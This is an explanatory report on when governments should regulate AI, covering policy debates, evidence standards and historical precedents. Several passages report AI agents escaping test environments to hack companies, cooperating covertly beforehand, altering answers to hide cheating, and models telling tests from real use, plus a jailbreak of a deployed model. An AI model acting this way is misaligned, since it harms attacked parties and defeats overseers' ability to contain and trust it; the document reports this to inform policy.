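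Rules on how AI is used may freeze business practices before anyone has found good ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples. A law may label all AI in insurance or hiring as "high-risk", although the tasks range from deciding who gets a job to reading scanned forms. A law that recognises only fully automated and human decisions can discourage companies from trying better forms of oversight in between.

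A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, takes the point further. The reviewer reads them as arguing that even if superintelligence does become dangerous one day, anything people do today to prepare for it will prove misdirected. The reviewer adds that the argument is against aggressive safety laws, such as the vetoed Californian bill, and leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

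The claim is too broad. A rule that requires companies to report serious incidents doesn't need to predict which incidents will occur, and the reports help legislators decide later what to regulate. Someone who waits without collecting such information may know little more at the end. The objection that rules may target the wrong thing also weakens over time. Amodei held it in 2024 but gave it up for four specific risks in 2026, after seeing what the models could do. People who still hold it should be able to say what would change their minds.

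### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" makes the fullest case for patience. They call AI "normal" because they think that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies and that it will change society over decades. They still consider it important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between better AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but building a reliable product takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost forty years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because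 they could not safely learn from large numbers of mistakes on the road.

Where errors are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that it had learned to predict sepsis from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had noticed the infection.

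If AI spreads this slowly, institutions have time to learn from its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using the time to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so such limits would need increasingly harsh enforcement. The limits would also leave society dependent on a few companies and badly prepared if a model leaked.

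In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026 after the restricted release of Mythos, the journalist Derek Thompson considered whether AI is normal. He accepted the economic argument, but pointed out that AI's dangerous abilities can emerge without even its developers expecting them. He thought this could justify extraordinary government action, including a ban on selling some products.

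Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence and had never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't need an organisation to adopt anything. For years, software tools have found security flaws on a scale that no person could match. Although anyone could download these tools, defenders gained a great deal from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition to AI will be rough, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to a model may help for a short time. But if rivals catch up within months, that time is useful mainly for repairing systems, so restricting models achieves little unless the government also funds the repairs.

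They point out the weakest part of the reply themselves. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to improve their defences, and the US government has a poor record at this kind of work. A president can restrict a few companies far more easily. Even if resilience is the better policy, it may come too late.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September, after Anthropic published data on how much of its own work AI was doing, Narayanan saw no sign that such a break was close. AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still needed engineers and released products only moderately faster. But Narayanan thought that a fully closed loop, in which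 AI builds its successors without people, could end human control. Narayanan called it a better target for regulation than computing power.

By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and wrote that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They still wanted resilience at the centre of policy and objected to protecting existing institutions for their own sake. Their position is closer to Amodei's proposed speed limit than their reputation suggests.

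The 2025 essay assumed that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. OpenAI's July 2026 incident counts against this, because the agents attacked other companies from inside a test environment. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a laboratory accident, but it still gives people time to adjust to changes in work and to regulate AI's ordinary uses.

### Delay costs lives and growth

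If AI will help cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay means avoidable deaths and poverty. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He takes delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The victims of a delay are harder to see than the victims of an accident, since nobody can say which patients an earlier cure would have saved.

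Bengio replies that a decision-maker has to weigh the benefits against the risks. Medical breakthroughs that doubled life expectancy would not be worth much if pursuing them created a serious risk that everyone would die or lose their freedom. It would be better to cure cancer a bit later than to take that risk. Ralston adds that many of the benefits don't require a superintelligent system. Researchers can build specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and businesses have barely begun to use the general models they already have.

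It is unclear how far specialised models can replace general ones, so Ralston's answer may understate the loss. But the loss also depends on what is holding up the cures. If clinical trials and approvals take most of the time, delaying the newest models by a few months will cause few deaths, and faster trials would save many more lives than avoiding the delay. Someone who believes that AI spreads slowly therefore cannot easily claim that a short delay would be deadly. The argument that delay does harm is much stronger against a ban with no end date, or against rules that keep a proven product from the public. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which are already safer than human drivers.

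Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that the money and talent now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. During a delay, growth in other industries would therefore partly offset the growth lost in AI.

### Urgency may serve the companies that warn

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from companies that sell it. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and rules modelled on what one company already does will hurt that company least. Some people therefore argue that the public should discount claims that action is urgent.

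Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all the proposals in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, including the one for embedded evaluators. The essay compares these evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors only because the law requires it. Evaluators at an AI company would work beside people who earn several times as much, and the evaluators would eventually want the same jobs. Karpf expects the result to resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

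After Amodei's second essay, Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares had risen about 8% in early trading. The rise fits the publicity theory, but it doesn't show why Amodei wrote the essay. In June, he had rejected the popular industry idea that AI merely needs better marketing, and said that people worry because they correctly see real risks.

The objection explains why some people speak up but doesn't show that they are wrong. Bengio, who has no AI company to protect, gives similar warnings and notes that many opponents of delay also have money at stake. The objection doesn't favour waiting either. It is useful for deciding who should write the rules, but helps little in deciding when. Karpf wants the government to take over the work from the companies, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that the commission could enforce the law against AI companies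 much more aggressively. If the companies cannot police themselves, outsiders have more reason to act soon.

### Repeated alarms may lose their force

False alarms make people slower to respond to the next alarm. If scientists and companies keep declaring emergencies, the public may stop listening before a real one comes, so those raising the alarm should save their warnings until the evidence is strong. Amodei's judgement that a pause made little sense in 2023 might seem to support this view, since people were demanding an extraordinary measure while the models were still weak.

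The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related argument. He says that people who really expect AI to cause disaster should be able to bet on it, and he asks them for predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias answers that they have already made some. They think that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might end in human extinction. Only the first belief matters much to an investor, and it led them to recommend shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which did very well.

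This defends their record on capabilities but not on catastrophe. If someone gives a 10% chance of disaster within a decade, several quiet years don't show that the estimate was wrong or right. Warnings that the public can check would do more for credibility. Amodei's September warning about agents taking over the internet can be checked because it came with a time limit. By September 2027, evaluators should be able to judge whether models have anything like that ability, even if no such attack takes place.

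There is little sign so far of the predicted fatigue. After more than three years of public warnings, the great majority of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll still wanted safety guardrails. It probably helped that the capabilities people had warned about kept arriving. If progress stalled for several years, loss of credibility would be a more serious worry.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

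Two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about when to act, because they may have different values. A patient with an incurable disease may reasonably accept more risk for the sake of faster research than a healthy parent of small children would. People may also disagree about how to weigh those two people's interests, and about how much worse human extinction would be than a disaster that most people survived. Some philosophers count all the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and on that view almost any delay that lowers the risk seems worthwhile.

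Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued for dealing with present harms first, and noted some evidence that improvements in AI had slowed. By late 2026 a slowdown was no longer a good reason to wait, since Amodei expected rapid improvement to continue, as did Kapoor and colleagues. Brookings also argued that researchers with limited resources should begin with the most urgent harms. That reason still stands, though people may now disagree about which harms are most urgent.

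The chance of catastrophe is a factual question too, but nobody knows how to measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar cases nor an exact model, so experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Bengio argues instead that, with so much at stake, people who say there is nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence. Who should carry the burden of proof is partly a question of values, and the answer settles many arguments about AI before anyone looks at the evidence.

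Narayanan and Kapoor also object to some policies on grounds of liberty. They hold that a democratic state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they argue that licensing AI models would do this if only some citizens believe in the danger. But a company that builds a risky system also imposes a risk on people who reasonably object to it. As Bengio points out, everyone bears the risk while the developers collect the profits. The principle therefore doesn't settle the matter, and people still have to decide whether the restriction or the risk is worse.

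### Doubting the institution rather than the danger

Even if the danger from AI is urgent, governments may not act well. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that people may misuse AI and that AI may act against human interests, but argues that governments would manage both risks poorly. It argues that regulators give too little weight to harm from inaction, and that small, well-organised groups win rules that harm everyone else. The essay also says that no government would seriously consider regulating misaligned AI. That claim is out of date, since members of Congress now openly discuss a ban on superintelligence, but the doubts about regulators' incentives remain.

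If the danger is urgent and the available institution is weak, the weakness is itself an urgent problem. One remedy is to give the institution a narrow task. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a model only for the four listed risks, with protection against political favouritism. Another remedy is to divide the power. Amodei expects AI to become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair the ordinary policymaking process, because society will need it for later technologies too.

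Bad institutions can also make preparation risky. A later government may be tempted to use an emergency power that a careful one would leave alone, so people who distrust the state have reason to ask for limits before the state builds the capacity to act. They should compare the state's likely mistakes with what companies would do without any rules, because companies will keep making decisions about AI while everyone else waits.

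## How much evidence should institutions require before they act?

Legislators have to decide how sure they should be of a danger before they act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve within months, but evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and assess. A government that acts early may lock in a measure that proves useless or harmful. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may have no protection in the meantime. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

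Evidence arrives slowly partly because the science is immature. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and test scores are a poor guide to how it will perform in real use. Some models can now tell a test from ordinary use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. The law can also limit what researchers test. Those who study whether AI helps people make biological weapons risk breaking security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless laboratory tasks instead.

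*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until researchers know more about the capabilities involved. This approach depends on having some warning, and the paper expects few sudden jumps in capability as long as computing power and other inputs grow steadily. The warning may still be short, as Claude Mythos Preview's leap in hacking ability showed.

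### What should count as evidence?

In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, pointed out in *Science* that each field of policy has its own idea of what counts as evidence. In health policy it generally means randomised trials or observational data, while economic policy also relies on theoretical forecasts. AI policy has no settled practice for deciding which evidence is credible or for combining studies that conflict.

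The group recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines, and did not propose a single type of proof. It judged that AI was already causing harm through scams, non-consensual sexual images, bias and privacy violations. The evidence was only partial for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control, and experts made very different predictions about them.

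Bommasani's group concluded that governments should use policy to produce the missing evidence:

- Governments would encourage companies to test models before release and to involve outside testers. The testers would disclose who paid them and how much time and access they had.
- Large AI companies would have to tell the public, as well as governments, more about their safety practices.
- Governments would monitor harm after release, for example through a database of incidents like the one that already exists for cyberattacks on American infrastructure.
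- The law would protect outside researchers who act in good faith. To measure misuse, researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards, which breaks most companies' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

### Why the available evidence may mislead

In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that governments should require strong evidence of the risks before they adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a government that sets the standard of evidence too high will neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased.

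Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, and the assistant threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a model makes openly harmful statements about a group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

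Industry also has a large role in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 article did not disclose company ties held by five of its 17 authors. The *Science* paper does list its authors' company ties.

Casper and colleagues expect these biases to hide harm, but some can exaggerate it. A company that sells AI has reason to publicise how powerful its models are, and laboratory tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice. Biased evidence is therefore a good reason to collect better evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is greater than it looks.

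### Does AI resemble tobacco and fossil fuels?

In the debates over tobacco and climate change, industry called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess who wrote three similar passages. In the first, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In the second, a 1990 paper, Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI bill SB 1047.

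The similar wording proves little, because people who really lack evidence would say much the same thing. What the industries knew matters more. Bommasani's group, which cites the same precedents, notes that the tobacco industry emphasized inconclusive studies when the harm was already documented, and that fossil-fuel companies misled the public although their own reports anticipated severe damage. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run that company's campaign of delay, but later broke with the company and called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

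AI companies also know things that the public doesn't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these include a model's training data, the safety problems they met and the results of internal tests, and some of their internal models are more capable than anything they sell. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the July 2026 escape of its agents. In August, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand, which emerged only after the disclosure. Governments can also keep evidence from the public. The same newsletter reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but would not publish it.

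Unlike the tobacco industry, which denied the danger of its products, leading AI companies warn about theirs. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) says that the companies building the most powerful systems admit that their products pose catastrophic risks. Another difference is that much of the dispute about AI concerns models that don't exist yet. No AI company has studies showing what its models will do in 2028, whereas a tobacco company could hide studies of cigarettes that people were already smoking.

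The precedents are therefore a strong argument for making companies disclose how their existing models behave and how people misuse them. They are a weaker argument about future models, because the companies are uncertain about those too. They also don't show that everyone who asks for more evidence is trying to cause delay.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule would supply the missing evidence.

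They list 15 measures of this kind:

- A public institute studies the risks, evaluates AI systems and recommends good practice.
- Developers register their frontier models and document each model's purpose and basic features. They assess its risks, have outsiders do the same, and report on how they plan to reduce those risks. They also document their security, their computing power, their shutdown procedures and the model's effects after release.
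- Governments see these documents in full and the public sees an edited version. Courts can compare a company's records with those of its competitors.
- Companies report serious incidents promptly and label AI-generated content, and the law protects whistleblowers.

The list includes comparing companies' records in court because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later count against the company in a lawsuit. If every developer had to keep records, a company with sparse records would stand out. But a company could still fill in the required forms and discuss its real worries by phone, so outside tests and whistleblower protection may reveal more than the paperwork.

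By the same authors' count, the European Union had nine of the 15 measures fully in place and five partly in place in February 2025. The United States had only the institute, and none of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare records. California and New York have since passed disclosure laws.

Casper and colleagues consider the burden small because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised the most demanding items. That is a fair answer for those three companies, but it doesn't show how much of a burden an outside assessment would be for a smaller developer.

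Casper's group and Bommasani's group want much the same thing on disclosure, outside testing and incident reports, but they disagree more about heavy measures. Bommasani's 2024 article asked for strong evidence before a government commits itself, while Casper and colleagues say only that a lack of evidence is a legitimate but not always decisive reason to wait.

### Matching the proof to the measure

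A government needs less evidence for a measure that is cheap and easy to reverse, because a mistake would do less harm. Suppose a major cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage. A reporting rule costs $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack if one is coming. The rule is worth having if the chance of an attack is above 1%. A ban that costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent the attack is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well for advanced AI, but the rule would need less evidence than the ban even if the exact numbers were different.

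| Measure | Cost if the danger is not real | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents and test results | Staff time | A plausible way for harm to occur, and facts that only developers have |
| Outside tests before release | Some delay, and access to company secrets | Signs that models are getting better at something dangerous |
| Temporary hold on one model | Lost income, and users without a service | A specific finding that the model adds to what attackers can already do |
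| Lasting ban on a type of model | Lost benefits, and intrusive enforcement | Strong independent evidence of severe harm that lighter measures would not prevent |

AI companies already apply a low standard of proof to some of their precautions. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against helping people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous in this way, but could not rule it out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That standard is reasonable for safeguards that a company can relax later, but it would be far too weak to justify a lasting ban, because few useful technologies could be shown to be harmless.

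The size and permanence of the harm also matter. If the harm could be permanent, a government may be right to impose even an expensive measure when the probability of harm is fairly low. It should still show that the measure would reduce the danger, since a ban that developers can avoid by moving abroad may be expensive and prevent little harm.

### How the evidence on cyberattacks changed

In 2024, criminals were already using generative AI, especially to deceive people with false messages and identities. There was much less evidence that the technology made attackers better at breaking into computers. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that scientists were still working towards a consensus on the risks of advanced AI, so in many cases it offered no confident view.

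This evidence was enough to justify incident reports, tests of models' hacking skills and protection for outside researchers. Governments could also have paid to repair insecure software, which was worth doing whether or not AI improved. But the evidence was too weak to justify blocking a model because of its hacking ability.

By early 2026 the evidence was much stronger. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, an AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covered research up to December 2025, still reported no known attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people. It also could not establish whether AI had made cyberattacks more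 frequent or severe overall.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Together these findings justified compulsory outside tests before release and a temporary hold on a model that did much better than its predecessors. They did not justify a ban on every model that can find software flaws, because defenders need the same skill to find the flaws first. Anthropic imposed the hold on itself, but a government without skilled testers would have had to take the company's word for how capable the model was.

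Two months later, the US government acted more forcefully on what seems to have been weaker evidence. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it would refuse cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

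The government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

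This account comes from a company that was losing money, and officials may have known things they did not tell it. But if the account is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and the evidence did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government could still have been right to act before it was certain. An emergency order can reasonably rest on a suspicion if the order states the suspicion and expires soon unless tests confirm it.

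Anthropic also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. These criteria are sensible, but the companies should not decide alone how high a score justifies action, because their own products are at stake.

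The government used a lighter measure for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the model only to trusted partners, at the government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. A short delay like this needs little evidence beyond the fact that a model is likely to be more capable and that nobody outside the company has tested it properly.

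The finding that AI had not carried out a whole attack by itself was out of date by December 2026, after the events of that summer. Hiscott and colleagues reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Bengio told the Security Council that agents had launched coordinated attacks on their own and altered their answers to hide that they were cheating.

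These events justify binding rules on how companies contain models during testing, a duty to report escapes quickly, and a power to stop a particular test or training run until the company shows that it can contain its agents. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have prevented these attacks, because the companies had not yet released the agents. The attacks alone do not justify a ban on all frontier development, since OpenAI's incident, the best known of them, did little damage. The case for a ban depends mainly on what more capable agents could do and whether people could undo it.

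### Are disclosure rules a first step to heavier ones?

Some developers oppose even light reporting requirements because they expect heavier rules to follow. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that legislators would go further only if the reported information persuaded them to, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

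Anthropic's history fits this answer. Mythos Preview's capabilities, rather than the disclosure laws, led Amodei to ask for a government power to block releases. But a reporting law does make the next step easier, because it defines which companies count as frontier developers and gives an agency staff and files. A later legislature could then add a licensing requirement with a short amendment. Officials might also use the reports for purposes that nobody debated when the law passed.

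Legislators can reduce these dangers by stating how the agency may use the reports and by requiring a new vote before it gains any power to block a model. Refusing to collect the information would not prevent heavier rules, because a government is likely to act after a frightening incident anyway. Without good information, it is more likely to choose the wrong measure.

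## How quickly did institutions respond to earlier technologies?

Institutions took from a year to several decades to respond to scientists' warnings about earlier technologies. Countries usually made their own rules well before they reached an international agreement. The table gives the dates for five well-known cases and the number of years since the first prominent warning.

| Technology | Prominent warning | First national rule | International agreement |
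|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976: US guidelines for government-funded research (2 years) | 2000: treaty on moving modified organisms across borders (26 years) |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1978: US ban on most aerosol uses (4 years) | 1987: Montreal Protocol (13 years) |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1946: US Atomic Energy Act (1 year) | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty (23 years) |
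| Heritable human gene editing | 2015 | Several countries banned it before 2015; China made it a crime in 2021 (6 years) | No worldwide treaty |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | Still under discussion in late 2026 | Still under discussion in late 2026 |

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack privately gave one of the first warnings about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genes from different organisms. He telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg put off part of the work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

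In 1973 other researchers moved a gene for antibiotic resistance into bacteria, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Britain set up an expert committee within days, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). Some European scientists suspected that the Americans wanted to protect their own lead, but researchers everywhere kept to the pause.

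In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter and five years after Pollack's call. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the guidelines set stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The riskiest experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some needed bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

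NIH could act quickly because it paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Legislators took longer. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, describes about five years of hearings, lawsuits and draft bills. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977, but Congress never passed a law.

The danger turned out to be minimal. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The precautions did have drawbacks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records a 1973 objection by Francis Black of Yale that safety measures would delay cancer research. A European laboratory in Heidelberg also built a high-security facility that soon became obsolete. But the guidelines were the kind of correctable decision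 that Collingridge recommended. They included a procedure for changing them, and NIH began to relax them within a few years.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and several other countries took similar steps. *Success in the making* (2012), a history by the UN Environment Programme, notes that these countries acted while the theory was still unproven, and that their bans did not stop CFC use from growing worldwide. Estimates of the damage varied widely from year to year, and some people used this to cast doubt on the whole theory.

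Twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, 11 years after the warning. It committed them to share information and gave UNEP a mandate to negotiate limits, but it set none. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. That was 13 years after the warning but only 28 months after the report of the hole. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* attributes the speed to the Vienna Convention, which had already given governments a process for negotiating. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

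DuPont, which had about a quarter of the CFC market, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Yet in 1986 a company spokesman still said there was "no immediate crisis". DuPont later supported the treaty. Rapid Transition Alliance explains that the 1978 aerosol ban had encouraged American companies to develop alternatives, which DuPont could then hope to sell in Europe. The ban was far too narrow to protect the ozone layer, but it probably made the later agreement easier to reach.

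### Nuclear weapons

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, a committee of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck sent the US government a secret report. They warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons for long, and that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely. They suggested demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead, but the government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

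Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, 14 months after the Franck Report. The Act put American nuclear technology under civilian control, but its secrecy rules cut off cooperation with Britain.

In June 1946, a year after the report, the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities. It would inspect countries and punish violators, and no country could veto a punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

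Later agreements were less ambitious. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. In 1963, 18 years after the Franck Report, the main nuclear powers banned all tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, 23 years after the report, and by then five countries had the bomb.

The treaty came late, but it may still have done a lot of good. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten ever have, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. American promises to defend allies probably also discouraged some countries from acquiring them.

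### Heritable human gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. Some governments restricted it long before anyone could do it reliably. Britain and Germany did so in 1990, and a 1997 European treaty prohibits it in the countries that have ratified it. From 2012, a cheap and precise tool called CRISPR made it much more practical.

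In March 2015 two groups of scientists published warnings against using CRISPR to make heritable changes in people. Some of these scientists had also led the 1970s call for a pause, as *Trust in Science* points out. Nine months later, in December, a summit convened by American, British and Chinese academies concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. In the same month Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials.

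These steps did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of twin girls with edited genes in November 2018. Chinese guidelines had prohibited the procedure since 2003, but they carried no serious penalty. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. An amendment that made the procedure itself a crime took effect in March 2021, six years after the scientists' warnings and a little over two years after the births. The early statements and laws may well have deterred other researchers, but one person who ignored them was enough to cause the harm.

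### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet created, would be made of mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, and that most antibiotics would probably not work on them. Scientists first warned against creating mirror organisms in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, but nobody assessed the danger thoroughly for another three decades. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling new evidence that the danger was not extraordinary.

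Institutions responded quickly to the warning about mirror life. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at making mirror organisms. The World Health Organization published its guidance in February 2026, 14 months after the warning. In March, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing.

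Binding rules have been slower. In July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised the United States to start work on legislation, treaties and talks with China at the same time, because all three take a long time. It argued that waiting for an accident before acting would be useless, since containment might already be impossible once the first organism existed. In November, almost two years after the warning, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still described the policy discussions as emerging.

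One obstacle is deciding what to forbid. Some scientists want to ban mirror ribosomes, which would build a mirror cell's proteins, while others consider them useful tools that are still far from a living cell. Some also question how dangerous mirror cells would be. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies.

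There is probably time to settle the questions about mirror life. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites an estimate that creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

### Two cases of early restriction

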